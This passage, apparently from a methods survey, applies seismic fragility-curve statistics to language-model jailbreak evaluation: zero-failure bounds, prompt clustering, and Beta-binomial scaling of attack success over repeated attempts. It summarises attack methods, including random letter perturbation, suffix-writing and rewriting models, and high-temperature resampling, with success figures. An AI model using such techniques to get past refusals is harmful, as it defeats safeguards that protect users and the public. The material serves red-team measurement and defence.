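The logistic and lognormal curves differ by at most about 1 percentage point at the tested strengths. At strength 0.5, half the weakest tested, the logistic estimate is about four times the lognormal one, and at strength 0.25 it is about 30 times as high. If a million conversations a month reached strength 0.5, the evaluator would expect about 1,200 failures a month from the lognormal curve and 4,600 from the logistic curve.

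The curves diverge at low strengths because a logistic curve over ln x eventually falls by a constant factor (here about 6) each time the strength halves, while the lognormal curve falls by a larger factor with each halving. We can't tell from the counts which curve is right, because they are only 1.2 times as probable under the lognormal fit as under the logistic one. Even if each strength had 1,000 trials and the percentages stayed the same, the logistic curve would only just fail a standard test of fit.

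Sampling error is also large in the tail. At strength 0.5, the 95 percent interval is 0.01 to 0.9 percent for the lognormal curve and 0.1 to 1.7 percent for the logistic one. Each interval assumes that its formula is correct, so neither includes uncertainty about the curve's shape. The evaluator can report both estimates or test at strength 0.5. In 2,000 trials there, she should see about 2 failures if the lognormal curve is right and about 9 if the logistic one is.

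The intervals for the observed rates in the table use Wilson's formula, which keeps them between 0 and 100 percent. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) instead uses Student's t-distribution on 250 success-or-failure results per model, which works for rates near 50 percent. But for 2 failures in 100, the usual symmetric interval runs from about −0.7 to 4.7 percent, and for no failures it has zero width. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that such intervals are usually far too narrow when a benchmark has fewer than a few hundred items. At the lowest levels of a fragility curve, they can be too narrow even with more trials, because there are so few failures.

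### Prompts that never failed

In an incremental test, the evaluator knows the intensity at which each prompt failed. For prompts that survived to the highest intensity, x_max, she has only a censored observation. If m of n prompts failed, at intensities x₁ to x_m, the log-likelihood is

Σ [ ln φ( ln(xᵢ/θ)/β ) − ln β ] + (n − m) · ln[ 1 − Φ( ln(x_max/θ)/β ) ],

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve. Each failed prompt contributes the density of capacities at the point where it failed, and each survivor contributes the probability of a capacity above x_max. Baker's printed formula leaves out the term −ln β. Anyone who programs it as printed will find that the fit favors ever larger dispersions.

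The six-story building's ten capacities, from 0.5 to 2.0 g, gave a median of 1.02 g and a dispersion of 0.43. If the engineer had stopped at 1.2 g, seven recordings would have caused collapse and three would not. The censored fit to these results gives a median of 1.01 g and a dispersion of 0.39. Dropping the three recordings that did not cause collapse would give 0.84 g and 0.32, making the building look weaker and more predictable than it is.

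An AI evaluator makes the same mistake if she reports the average strength of successful attacks and ignores the requests on which no attack succeeded. The formula also assumes that a strong enough attack would have succeeded on those requests. If some of them would resist attacks of any strength, the curve needs a ceiling below 100%.

### Data that cannot fix a curve

Some results don't determine a curve at all. Van Biesbroeck and colleagues identify three kinds of such degenerate data, and maximum likelihood breaks down on each:

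- When no trial fails, the likelihood keeps rising as the median moves to the right. Software either stops with a warning or reports an enormous median whose value depends on when it gave up.
- When every trial fails, the median moves toward zero in the same way.
- When one cut-off separates all failures from all passes, for instance with no failures at strengths 1 and 2 and nothing but failures at 4 and 8, a vertical step anywhere between 2 and 4 fits perfectly. The estimated dispersion shrinks toward zero, and the data give no reason to prefer one position over another.

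Tests at fixed levels can produce a similar problem. If 100 trials at each of strengths 1, 2 and 4 produce 0, 0 and 50 failures, the best fit is a step at 4, even though the trials at 4 include both failures and passes. A reader who saw only the fitted parameters would conclude that the model never fails below 4, but the data are also compatible with a failure rate of 1 percent at strength 2. To estimate the slope, the evaluator needs failures at two or more levels, with some passes among them.

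Small samples often cause degenerate data, and a good intensity measure can make the problem more common, because failures and passes overlap less when the measure predicts failure better. In the simulated reactor pipe that Van Biesbroeck and colleagues tested, degenerate samples were generally more frequent with spectral acceleration, the better measure for that pipe, than with peak ground acceleration.

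The ordinary bootstrap can add to the problem when failures are rare. If one of 40 trials failed, about 36 percent of the resamples will contain no failure, so no curve can be fitted to them. The evaluator has to decide how to handle these resamples, and discarding them without reporting it makes the model look more dangerous than the data support.

### What a constrained prior assumes

Bayesian methods can produce an estimate from degenerate data, but not with every prior. The evaluator starts with a prior, a distribution describing how plausible each pair of θ and β is before testing, and multiplies it by the likelihood. For degenerate data, the likelihood doesn't approach zero as β becomes very small or very large. With many common priors, the product therefore has an infinite total, so it can't be scaled into a probability distribution or used to calculate an interval.

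Van Biesbroeck, Gauchy and colleagues (2023), in *Reference prior for Bayesian estimation of seismic fragility curves*, derived a prior meant to let the data influence the result as much as possible, known as the Jeffreys prior. They reported that it prevents step-shaped curves. Their 2025 paper limits that claim, because with degenerate data the Jeffreys prior also leads to an infinite total. It proposes a constrained version, which is approximately proportional to

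1 / [ θ · (β^(1−γ) + β^(3−γ)) ] · exp( −(ln θ − μ)² / (2σ² + 2β²) ).

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the logarithm of intensity in the expected environment. The constant γ, between 0 and 2, controls the strength of the constraint, and γ = 0 gives the Jeffreys prior. In simulated tests, values of γ from 0.1 to 1.9 gave nearly the same average accuracy. Step-shaped estimates can still occur with very few tests. Only a prior that strongly rules out small dispersions would prevent them, and such a prior would be wrong for a system that really does fail abruptly.

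This prior assumes that the median probably lies near the intensities the system will meet. For a pipe in a reactor, engineers can calculate those intensities from the earthquakes expected at the site. AI evaluators usually have no such distribution. If one evaluator considers attacks costing $1 to $100 and another considers $1 to $10,000, the middle of the range on a logarithmic scale is $10 for the first and $100 for the second. If the system never fails in testing, much of the difference between their estimated medians will come from the choice of range. An evaluator who uses such a prior should therefore publish it and show how the estimate changes under another reasonable prior.

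### What zero failures establish

A test without failures can't fix a curve, but it does put an upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5 percent gives the 95 percent upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 300 trials the bound is 0.99 percent. The 3/n approximation behind FAR.AI's $14,200 bound is called the rule of three. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) traces it to medicine, where doctors need limits on the risk of complications they haven't yet seen. *R-BED* (2026), a proposal for evaluating AI systems by the consequences of their failures, uses the exact formula to calculate that 29 trials without a failure bring the bound below 10 percent and 299 bring it below 1 percent. It stresses that these trials must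 come from the conditions in which people will use the system.

If the 300 trials are spread evenly over three attack strengths, and failures never become rarer as strength increases, the bound is different at each strength. For the strongest attack, only its own 100 trials count, and the bound is 3.0 percent. For the middle one, the trials at the strongest level also count, because a model that survived a stronger attack would have done at least as well against a weaker one. That gives 200 trials and a bound of 1.5 percent. For the weakest, all 300 trials count, and the bound is 1 percent.

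A test run with no failures is weaker evidence of safety when the failures of concern are rarer. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares a model that fails at a given rate with one that fails half as often. If the rates are 1 and 0.5 percent, passing all 520 prompts multiplies the odds in favor of the safer model by about 14. If the rates are 0.1 and 0.05 percent, it multiplies the odds by only 1.3, because even the worse model would pass all 520 prompts 59 percent of the time. Kaur concludes that existing benchmarks are large enough to test for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare catastrophic ones.

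A published zero doesn't always allow this calculation. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines zero and near-zero results from AI developers and finds that they use very different units. One OpenAI result counts repeated runs of a single task, while an Anthropic result counts tasks, with the model given 30 attempts at each. The paper also notes that a reported 0 percent may not mean zero failures if the developer gives neither the number of trials nor the rounding rule. For instance, two failures in 500 trials round to 0 percent.

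### Counting prompts instead of trials

All of these formulas assume independent trials, but repeated responses to the same base prompt are not independent. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, uses the ecology term "pseudoreplication" for pooling such repeats as independent results.

Suppose the 100 trials at each strength in the invented example came from 20 base prompts with five responses each. If results from the same prompt have a correlation of 0.3, the 100 trials give about as much information as 45 independent ones, and the confidence interval for the failure rate should be nearly 1.5 times as wide. The effect can be larger in real benchmarks. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) analyzed a reading test that asks many questions about each passage. Treating questions about the same passage as a group gave a standard error of 1.34 points, compared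 with 0.44 when all questions were treated as independent.

Extra responses to the same prompt average out only the randomness in the model's replies. In Miller's example, where the prompts' average scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, collecting two responses per prompt instead of one reduces the variance by a third, and collecting four reduces it by half. The reduction can't exceed two thirds, however many responses are collected.

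To put an interval around a whole curve, Mai and colleagues use the bootstrap on single earthquake simulations. An evaluator with several trials per prompt can adapt it by resampling prompts:

1. Draw as many base prompts as the test contains, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Take every trial of each drawn prompt, at all levels of intensity.
3. Fit a curve to these trials.
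4. Repeat this at least 1,000 times, and at each intensity report the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the curves.

*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a software library for comparing language models, includes a resampling function of this kind for single scores. *MemForm* (2026), a benchmark of attacks that plant false memories in AI agents, resamples whole test cases for the same reason. But with few prompts, methods that correct for grouping still tend to understate the uncertainty. *GYROval* gives about 50 groups as the usual minimum and notes that with 11 to 20 groups, a test meant to have a 5 percent false-alarm rate has a rate of 8 to 12 percent.

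The evaluator also needs to report failures and trials in the same unit. Kaur gives an example from the model card (the published safety summary) for Claude 2, an older Anthropic model. Anthropic tested 328 harmful prompts and found four on which the model gave a response worse than a standard refusal. That is 1.2 percent of prompts, with a 95 percent interval of 0.33 to 3.09 percent. But Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, or 1,640 in all, and the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses. If one harmful response was enough to flag a prompt, the four prompts produced between 4 and 20 of them, so the rate per response could be from 0.24 to 1.2 percent.

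For human testers, the independent unit can be even larger. When an expert sends a hundred prompts and adapts each one to the previous reply, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial.

Clustering matters most when no trials fail. Suppose 300 clean trials come from 20 prompts. If the model always responds to a given prompt in the same way, the test contains only 20 independent results, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 14 percent instead of 1 percent. The evaluator can't estimate the correlation between trials of the same prompt from this data, because all the results are identical and bootstrapping them produces only zeros. She has to take the correlation from a similar test in which some trials failed, or report the bound for 20 prompts.

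### Noise in the measured intensity

Engineers who study damage after an earthquake know which buildings failed, but they have to estimate the shaking wherever there was no seismic station. Bodenmann, Baker and Stojadinović (2023), in *Accounting for ground motion uncertainty in empirical seismic fragility modeling*, simulated damage to 500 buildings with only two stations nearby. The true dispersion was 0.65. When they treated the estimated shaking as exact, the fitted dispersion was 0.92, and the median for the milder damage state rose from 0.20 to 0.25 g.

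The curve flattens because some buildings recorded at 0.2 g actually experienced 0.1 g and others 0.4 g. In the simplest case, the true intensities scatter around the recorded value with a standard deviation of σ on the logarithmic scale. This scatter flattens the curve just as differences between buildings do, so the measured dispersion is √(β² + σ²) instead of β. If β and σ are both 0.4, the failure probability at half the median intensity appears to be 11 percent instead of 4. Above the median, the system looks safer than it is. More trials make the estimate more precise but don't remove this bias.

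Bodenmann and colleagues fitted curves in two ways to data on 56,400 masonry buildings from the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake in Italy. For taller buildings of the most vulnerable type, at a spectral acceleration of 0.25 g, the usual method gave a 30 percent chance of very heavy damage or collapse. A Bayesian model that estimates the shaking and the curve together gave 5 percent. The Bayesian model needs outside information about the errors in the shaking estimates, because damage counts alone can't show whether a gradual curve comes from varied buildings or badly measured shaking. Here that information came from seismic stations and from models of how shaking varies between nearby places.

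AI evaluators can avoid much of this error because they control their tests. They can log the tokens, operations or dollars used in each trial and fit the curve to those values instead of a planned budget. Expert hours are harder to record accurately, especially if testers estimate them afterwards. An exam score is also a noisy measure of an attacker's skill, so a curve over the capability gap is probably flatter than a curve over true skill would be. It is still the right curve for predicting failures from exam scores, provided those scores are as noisy as the ones used to fit it.

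### Floors, ceilings and falling rates

The lognormal formula rises from zero to 100 percent. A model may behave otherwise even with a perfect judge. If it complies with some harmful requests when nobody attacks it, its curve has a floor, c. If it resists some requests at any strength, perhaps because a separate filter blocks them, its curve has a ceiling, d. The evaluator can fit both:

p = c + (d − c) · Φ( ln(x/θ) / β ).

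In this formula, θ is the intensity at which the failure rate is halfway between the floor and the ceiling, so it's no longer the intensity at which half of all trials fail.

Leaving out a floor can make the estimated failure rate in the lower tail much too low. In the invented example, the lognormal curve predicts a failure rate of 0.12 percent at strength 0.5. If 2 of 100 unaltered prompts also fail, the rate at that strength is probably close to 2 percent, and the two failures at strength 1 may have nothing to do with the attack. Probit regression on ln x can't include the unaltered prompts, because their strength is zero and the logarithm of zero is undefined. Evaluators may leave them out for that reason alone, but they should run those trials anyway and use them to estimate c.

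Leaving the ceiling out of the fit distorts the lower tail as well as the upper end of the curve. Suppose the true curve has a ceiling of 60 percent, θ = 2 and β = 0.4, and that 200 trials at each of the strengths 1, 2, 4 and 8 produce the expected 5, 60, 115 and 120 failures. An ordinary lognormal curve fitted to these counts spreads out to follow the plateau, with a median of 4.5 and a dispersion of 1.13. At strength 0.5 it predicts a failure rate of 2.6 percent, more than 150 times the true rate of 0.016 percent. The misfit is easy to see within the tested range, because the curve predicts 18 failures at strength 1 and there were 5. The evaluator should compare the fitted and observed counts before using the parameters.

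When Van Biesbroeck and colleagues plotted their reactor pipe's failure rate against peak ground acceleration, it leveled off at between 50 and 80 percent, depending on the limit state, at the strongest shaking in their data. They attribute this to the choice of intensity measure, since spectral acceleration gave a complete curve. An attack's success rate can plateau for a similar reason, if more of the same attack no longer makes it stronger. A plateau may also mean that some requests are safe from every attack. If the tests end before the rate levels off, the data can't distinguish a ceiling from a slow rise. Three levels are also too few to fit a floor and a ceiling in addition to θ and β.

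When each level has its own prompts, the observed failure rate can fall by chance from one level to the next. For example, 30 failures in 100 trials at one strength and 22 in 100 at the next differ by 8 percentage points, but the standard error of the difference is about 6. If the evaluator has good reason to believe the true rate never falls, she can average the two and use 26 percent for both. A drop from 60 failures to 30 is too large to put down to chance. It may mean that the model can no longer interpret a heavily altered prompt. The lognormal curve always rises, so it would fit such data badly, and she should report the separate rates instead. There may also be no single median, because the failure rate can cross 50 percent more than once.

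### Checking the lognormal shape

With enough data, an evaluator can estimate the curve without choosing a formula for it. Mai and colleagues ran 20,000 simulated earthquakes on their three-story steel frame and estimated the curve in two ways that assume no overall shape. The first takes all the ground motions within 25 percent of a chosen intensity, adjusts the drifts slightly to that intensity, and counts how many exceed the limit. The second, kernel density estimation, gives motions more weight the closer they are to the chosen intensity. The two methods agreed closely, so the researchers used them to judge two lognormal fits. They fitted one curve to the failures and passes by maximum likelihood. For the other, they fitted a regression line (or two joined lines) to the logarithms of drift and intensity, then calculated the chance of exceeding the limit from the scatter around it.

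The table gives the median intensity in g for each method.

| Intensity measure | Drift limit | No assumed shape | Lognormal, maximum likelihood | Lognormal, from regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak ground acceleration | 0.7% | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| Peak ground acceleration | 1.5% | 1.08 | 1.10 | 0.87 |
| Peak ground acceleration | 2.5% | 1.82 | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Spectral acceleration | 0.7% | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
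| Spectral acceleration | 1.5% | 1.53 | 1.66 | 1.47 |
| Spectral acceleration | 2.5% | 3.04 | 2.82 | 3.29 |

Maximum likelihood estimates of the median were within 3 percent of the reference with peak ground acceleration and within 9 percent with spectral acceleration. Regression estimates were off by up to 19 percent. With spectral acceleration, the regression medians were no worse overall than the maximum likelihood ones, but the regression curves at the two higher drift limits still clearly differed from the reference. Regression assumes that drifts scatter around the line with the same bell-shaped spread at every intensity, which Mai and colleagues found to be untrue. An AI evaluator makes the same assumption if she fits a straight line to a judge's numerical harmfulness scores and uses it to calculate how often they exceed a threshold.

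In the reactor pipe study, with spectral acceleration and well-chosen tests, the lognormal curve stopped getting noticeably more accurate after about 100 tests. Many AI evaluations run more tests than that in an afternoon. Evaluators can plot the observed failure rate at each level, with an interval that accounts for repeated prompts, and draw the lognormal curve over it as a summary. Reporting the raw counts also lets other researchers fit a different curve later.

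## Failure over repeated attempts

Many jailbreak studies plot ASR@N, the share of requests for which a jailbreak succeeds within N attempts, against N. This curve rises even if no attempt is stronger than the last, so it differs from a fragility curve despite looking like one. A building with a 0.1 percent chance of collapsing in any one year has a 4.9 percent chance of collapsing within 50 years, though neither the building nor the earthquakes have changed. ASR@N resembles this 50-year risk, whereas a fragility curve shows how the same building's chance of collapse changes with the strength of shaking.

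If a prompt fails with probability p on each attempt, independently of the others, then

P(at least one failure in N attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

The attempt on which a prompt first fails is therefore partly a matter of luck. Even if all prompts had the same small p, the natural logarithm of that attempt number would have a standard deviation of about 1.28. A lognormal curve fitted over attempts would include this luck in its dispersion (β), and β² would be the sum of the squares of 1.28 and the spread between prompts. Biroli estimates the spread between prompts at 0.55 for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and 1.76 for the 7B version. Over attempts, the total dispersions would be about 1.4 and 2.2, so the two models would differ less in total dispersion than in the spread between prompts.

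### Equal averages, different curves

Suppose every prompt fails 1 percent of the time on one model, while on a second model a tenth of the prompts fail 10 percent of the time and the rest never fail. ASR@1 is 1 percent for both. After ten attempts per prompt, the rate is 9.6 percent for the first model and 6.5 percent for the second. After 100 attempts, the rates are 63 and 10 percent. The second model's rate can't exceed 10 percent because the other prompts never fail.

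An evaluator who knows only the average failure rate can't tell which curve describes her model. If she puts the average into the formula above, she gets 63 percent for both models. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026), a study of language models on reasoning problems, traces this kind of overestimate to Jensen's inequality. The survival probability (1 − p)^N is a convex function of p, so its average over prompts is at least as large as its value at the average p. The formula therefore gives an upper limit on ASR@N when p varies across prompts.

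The 63 percent figure is correct for an attacker who tries 100 randomly chosen requests once each, where it is the chance of at least one failure for both models. ASR@N applies to an attacker who wants an answer to one particular request and keeps trying.

### The Beta-binomial law

Failure rates in real tests usually vary from prompt to prompt over a wide range. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, describe this variation with a Beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions for numbers between 0 and 1. It has two positive parameters, α and b (many papers write β for b), and its density is proportional to

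p^(α−1) · (1 − p)^(b−1).

The average failure rate is α/(α + b). The smaller α is, the more the prompts cluster near a failure rate of zero.

A prompt with failure rate p survives N attempts with probability (1 − p)^N. To average this over all prompts, multiply it by the density and integrate over p. The extra factor only raises the exponent of (1 − p), so the integral is another Beta function, with b + N in place of b:

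1 − ASR@N = B(α, b + N) / B(α, b) = Γ(α + b) · Γ(b + N) / [ Γ(b) · Γ(α + b + N) ].

Here B is the Beta function and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. If α and b are both 1, every failure rate is equally common and the formula reduces to 1/(N + 1), so a tenth of the prompts survive nine attempts. For large N, the ratio Γ(b + N)/Γ(α + b + N) approaches N^(−α), which gives

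1 − ASR@N ≈ [ Γ(α + b) / Γ(b) ] · N^(−α).

This is a power law. If α is 0.5, an attacker needs 100 times as many attempts to reduce the share of surviving prompts by a factor of ten.

To estimate α and b, the evaluator makes n attempts on each of K prompts and records the number of successes, kᵢ, for each one. She then maximizes

Σ ln B(kᵢ + α, n − kᵢ + b) − K · ln B(α, b).

This is better than first calculating a success rate for each prompt and then fitting a Beta distribution to the rates, because those rates are noisy when n is small. A prompt with no successes in ten attempts could have a true success rate of zero or of several percent.

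The same parameters determine how much repeated attempts on one prompt help in estimating the average failure rate. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) derives the correlation between two attempts on the same item as 1/(α + b + 1). For one attack in Feng and colleagues' study, α is 0.16 and b is 0.44, so the correlation is about 0.63. By the formula for clustered trials, 100 attempts on one request then give as much information about the average failure rate as 1.6 attempts on separate requests.

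### Predicting 1,000 attempts from 100

Feng and colleagues call their method SABER, for scaling-aware Best-of-N estimation of risk. They tested it on 159 HarmBench requests with three attacks, two models and two judges. One attack randomly changes letters and capitalization, another uses a model trained to write suffixes (ADV-LLM), and the third uses a model trained to rewrite the request (Jailbreak-R1). They made 10,000 attempts per request for each of the twelve combinations to measure the actual ASR@1000. They then tried to predict it from 100 of those attempts, picked at random for each request.

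Their main estimator starts from the observed ASR@n and uses the power law only for the remaining distance:

predicted ASR@N = 1 − (1 − ASR@n) · (n/N)^α.

If 80 percent of requests have failed by attempt 100 and α is 0.4, the share that has not failed by attempt 1,000 should be 0.2 × 0.1^0.4, or about 8 percent. The comparison method puts each request's observed failure rate, p, into 1 − (1 − p)^N, so a request with no failures in 100 attempts gets a zero chance of ever failing. But a request that fails on average once in 500 attempts has an 82 percent chance of getting through the first 100 without a failure, and only a 14 percent chance of getting through 1,000.

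The table gives the results with the HarmBench classifier as judge, in percent except for α.

| Attack | Model | Fitted α | Actual ASR@1000 | Simple prediction | SABER prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix writer | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.16 | 75.2 | 63.4 | 74.3 |
| Suffix writer | Llama 3.1 8B | 1.44 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Random letter changes | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.37 | 92.6 | 77.2 | 89.4 |
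| Random letter changes | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.81 | 97.6 | 81.1 | 96.4 |
| Rewriting model | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.99 | 100.0 | 97.5 | 99.7 |
| Rewriting model | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 98.7 | 86.5 | 96.4 |

Across all twelve combinations, the simple method is off by 12.04 percentage points on average and SABER by 1.66. The paper's introduction gives SABER's error as 1.25 points, but the abstract gives 1.66, which matches the average of the twelve errors in the results table.

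SABER's predictions of attack success are too low in nine of the twelve cases and too high in two, so it usually understates the risk. The errors look larger when measured by the requests that survive. In the worst case, SABER predicted that 17.5 percent of requests would survive 1,000 attempts, and 11.4 percent did. The observed figures come from the judge's verdicts on the full set of attempts, so the study tests the extrapolation and not the judge.

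The two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini with the lowest ASR@1000 switch order as the number of attempts grows. The fitted distributions give an ASR@1 of about 27 percent for the suffix writer and about 15 percent for random letter changes. By 15 attempts, the letter changes have the higher success rate, and at 1,000 attempts they reach 93 percent, compared with 75 percent for the suffix writer. The suffix writer succeeds on many requests almost at once and makes little progress on the others, which is consistent with its low α.

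Feng and colleagues also solve the formula for the number of attempts needed to reach a chosen ASR. From 200 attempts per request, they predicted that random letter changes would need 466 attempts to break 95 percent of requests on Llama 3.1 8B. The actual number was 484. The formula implies that risk grows slowly with N when α is small, although they state the opposite. On GPT-4.1-mini, the formula gives about 6,000 attempts for letter changes to reach 95 percent (α = 0.37) and about 20 million for the suffix writer (α = 0.16).

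An extrapolation to 20 million attempts shouldn't be taken literally. A Beta distribution gives no prompt a failure rate of exactly zero, so it predicts that every request will eventually fail. To allow for a ceiling below 100 percent, Feng and colleagues suggest adding a share π of unbreakable requests, which changes the law to

ASR@N ≈ (1 − π) · { 1 − [ Γ(α + b) / Γ(b) ] · N^(−α) }.

Estimating π is difficult because a request that fails on average once in 10,000 attempts has a 99 percent chance of not failing in 100 attempts, so it looks the same as one that never fails. After 10,000 attempts each, 63 percent of such requests would have failed at least once.

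The Beta distribution passed a goodness-of-fit test in nine of the twelve combinations. Feng and colleagues attribute the other three results to an unusual number of requests with failure rates near 0 or 1. With only 159 requests, passing the test is weak evidence that the distribution fits the hardest few requests, and the law depends most on those requests at large N.

### Dividing the attempts between prompts

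With a fixed budget, an evaluator has to choose between more prompts and more attempts on each. Feng and colleagues simulated a budget of 10,000 attempts with α = 0.4 and b = 4. They estimated α most precisely with about ten attempts on each of 1,000 prompts. On real data, the average prediction error was 1.7 points with all 159 requests, 2.1 with 80, and 2.9 with 40.

She doesn't have to treat all prompts equally, either. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, also fit a Beta-binomial model, but they spend most of the budget on the hardest prompts. A prompt that fails 25 percent of the time and one that fails 75 percent of the time are both almost certain to have failed within 50 attempts, so measuring the difference between them hardly improves a prediction for 1,000. For a simplified estimator, Kazdan and colleagues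 derive the best number of attempts on a prompt with failure rate p as proportional to

√[ p · (1 − p)^(2N−1) ].

This expression is largest at p = 1/(2N), so for ASR@1000 the most valuable prompts are those that fail about once in 2,000 attempts. The evaluator doesn't know the rates in advance, so the method always makes its next attempt on the prompt that looks hardest so far, choosing the least-tested one in a tie. In simulations, the method helped most when a few prompts were much harder than the rest.

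If she has already made at least N attempts on every prompt, she needs no distribution at all. For a prompt with c successes in n attempts, the unbiased estimate is

1 − C(n − c, N) / C(n, N),

where C counts the ways of choosing a subset. The fraction is the chance that N attempts picked at random from the n contain none of the successes. With 3 successes in 100, it gives an ASR@10 of 27.3 percent.

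### Where power laws come from

The average follows a power law even though the survival probability of each single prompt falls exponentially. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) attribute this to the mixture of prompts. They reanalyzed data from a 2024 study by Hughes and colleagues, who had tried to jailbreak Claude, GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 3 models by repeatedly sending randomly altered versions of 159 prompts.

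After N attempts, most prompts with failure rates well above 1/N have failed, and most with rates well below 1/N have survived. The surviving share is therefore close to the share with rates below 1/N. If the share of prompts with a rate below x shrinks in proportion to x^α as x approaches zero, the surviving share shrinks in proportion to (1/N)^α, which is N^(−α). Schaeffer and colleagues prove this and, under mild conditions, the converse. Each prompt's chance of survival still falls exponentially, but prompts with high failure rates tend to drop out first, so the remaining ones have lower and lower rates.

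One model in the data, Llama 3 8B, didn't follow a power law. Its survival curve fell faster because it had no tail of very hard prompts to slow the decline. Schaeffer and colleagues found that every prompt had succeeded on it within the permitted number of attempts.

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, give a formula that covers both cases:

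1 − ASR@N ≈ C · N^(−ν) · e^(−μN).

Here C is a constant, ν corresponds to α, and e^(−μ) is the highest probability of a safe response that any prompt approaches. If some prompts are almost perfectly safe, μ is zero and only the power law remains. If even the safest prompt fails 1 percent of the time, μ is about 0.01 and at most 0.004 percent of prompts survive 1,000 attempts. In the paper's experiments, survival followed a power law when the attacker only resampled responses. When the attacker also added optimized text to the prompt, survival fell much faster on small open models such as Llama 3.2 3B but stayed close to a power law on a stronger GPT model.

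Biroli disputes the power law itself. On Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the local exponent, which is the slope of survival against N on logarithmic scales, rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 at several hundred. Under a Beta law the slope also starts low but should level off at α, and Biroli found no sign that it does. In his model, the failure rates have a roughly lognormal distribution, with a tail near zero that is thinner than any power law. When fitted to tests with up to 100 altered versions of each prompt, it predicted survival at up to 10,000 versions to within a factor of about 1.2 for both Qwen models. The Beta law was off by factors of about 1.7 and 2. These results are compatible with SABER's small errors, because an error of a point or two in ASR@N can be a large relative error in the share of prompts that survive.

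Biroli also offers a simpler explanation for exponential decay, based on a benchmark's limited number of prompts. Once all but the hardest prompt have almost certainly failed, the surviving share depends on that one prompt and must fall exponentially. With 400 prompts and Granite Guardian as judge, this happened on the 3B model after about 100 attempts, but with the stricter HarmBench classifier it hadn't happened by 10,000.

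The gap between the two judges suggests that false alarms are another cause of the decay, because a constant rate of false alarms also produces exponential decay. Granite flagged at least 90 of the 10,000 responses to each prompt. Only 14 percent of its flags were correct in Biroli's human audit, so false alarms may account for much of the early decay.

These disagreements matter when an evaluator forecasts ASR@N by the common method of fitting a straight line on logarithmic axes and extending it. Kazdan and colleagues object that the points on such a line aren't equally precise, and that they aren't independent, since ASR@10 and ASR@11 come from the same attempts. A power law may also appear only at large N. Suppose the share of prompts that survive N attempts is 0.8/N + 0.1/N^0.2. This share falls from 90 percent after 1 attempt to 14 percent after 10, mostly because of the first term.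 A straight line through those two points predicts that 0.06 percent of prompts will survive 10,000 attempts, but the true share is 1.6 percent.

### One attempt against 392

Repetition can also make one attack method look better than another. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a 2023 study by Huang and colleagues that compared two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat. A gradient attack (GCG) succeeded on 31 percent of requests. Huang and colleagues' own method, which leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings for sampling responses, succeeded on 89 percent.

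The first figure counts one response per prompt, generated after 500 steps of optimization. For the second, Huang and colleagues sampled eight responses under each of 49 settings, or 392 per prompt. A scoring model picked the most promising response, and the attack succeeded if the judge accepted it. The second figure is close to an ASR@392. A prompt that elicits a failure 1 percent of the time has a 98 percent chance of eliciting at least one in 392 attempts. The two rates estimate different quantities, so comparing them can't show which attack is more effective. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest testing responses from 392 of the gradient attack's 500 steps, instead of only the last.

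They also checked whether the sampling settings themselves weaken the model. For the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2, they collected 49 responses to each of 100 prompts under each of the 49 settings. The success rate of a single response stayed near 20 percent under almost all settings and changed only at the highest temperatures, where the model samples most randomly. The chance of at least one success in 49 responses rose steadily with temperature.

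The distribution of failure rates again explains the result. A higher temperature lowered the failure rate of many prompts but raised that of others from practically zero to slightly above it, which is often enough to produce at least one failure in 49 attempts. In an extreme case, if a fifth of the prompts always fail and the rest never do, ASR@1 and ASR@49 are both 20 percent. If every prompt fails a fifth of the time, ASR@1 is still 20 percent, but ASR@49 is nearly 100 percent.

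Chouldechova and colleagues then tested repetition alone as an attack. They sent Llama 2 7B Chat the 160 prompts from Chu and colleagues' comparison of 17 jailbreak methods, without altering them. With 50 responses per prompt at a temperature of 2.0, at least one response was a successful jailbreak for 83 percent of the prompts. Chu and colleagues had reported 88 percent for the best of the 17 methods on this model, with about 50 attempts, and less than 60 percent for most of the others. But Chu and colleagues' baseline was a single attempt with the unaltered prompt.

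The 83 percent may include responses that aren't harmful, because many of the 160 prompts are harmless or borderline and very random sampling can produce garbled text. If the judge wrongly flagged 2 percent of safe responses, 64 percent of prompts that received only safe responses would still count as failures within 50 attempts. The two studies also used different judges, so 83 and 88 percent can't be compared directly. The same false alarms can inflate the score of any jailbreak that gets 50 attempts, so a new method should have to beat repetition with the same number of attempts, settings and judge.

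### Time to failure

Survival analysis offers another way to study repeated attempts. Doctors use it to describe how long patients live after a treatment, including patients who are still alive when the study ends. *Quantifying LLM Safety Degradation Under Repeated Attacks Using Survival Analysis* (Topol, 2026) applies it to three small open models. Topol sent each of 60 HarmBench prompts up to ten times, word for word, starting a new conversation each time and stopping when the judge found a jailbreak.

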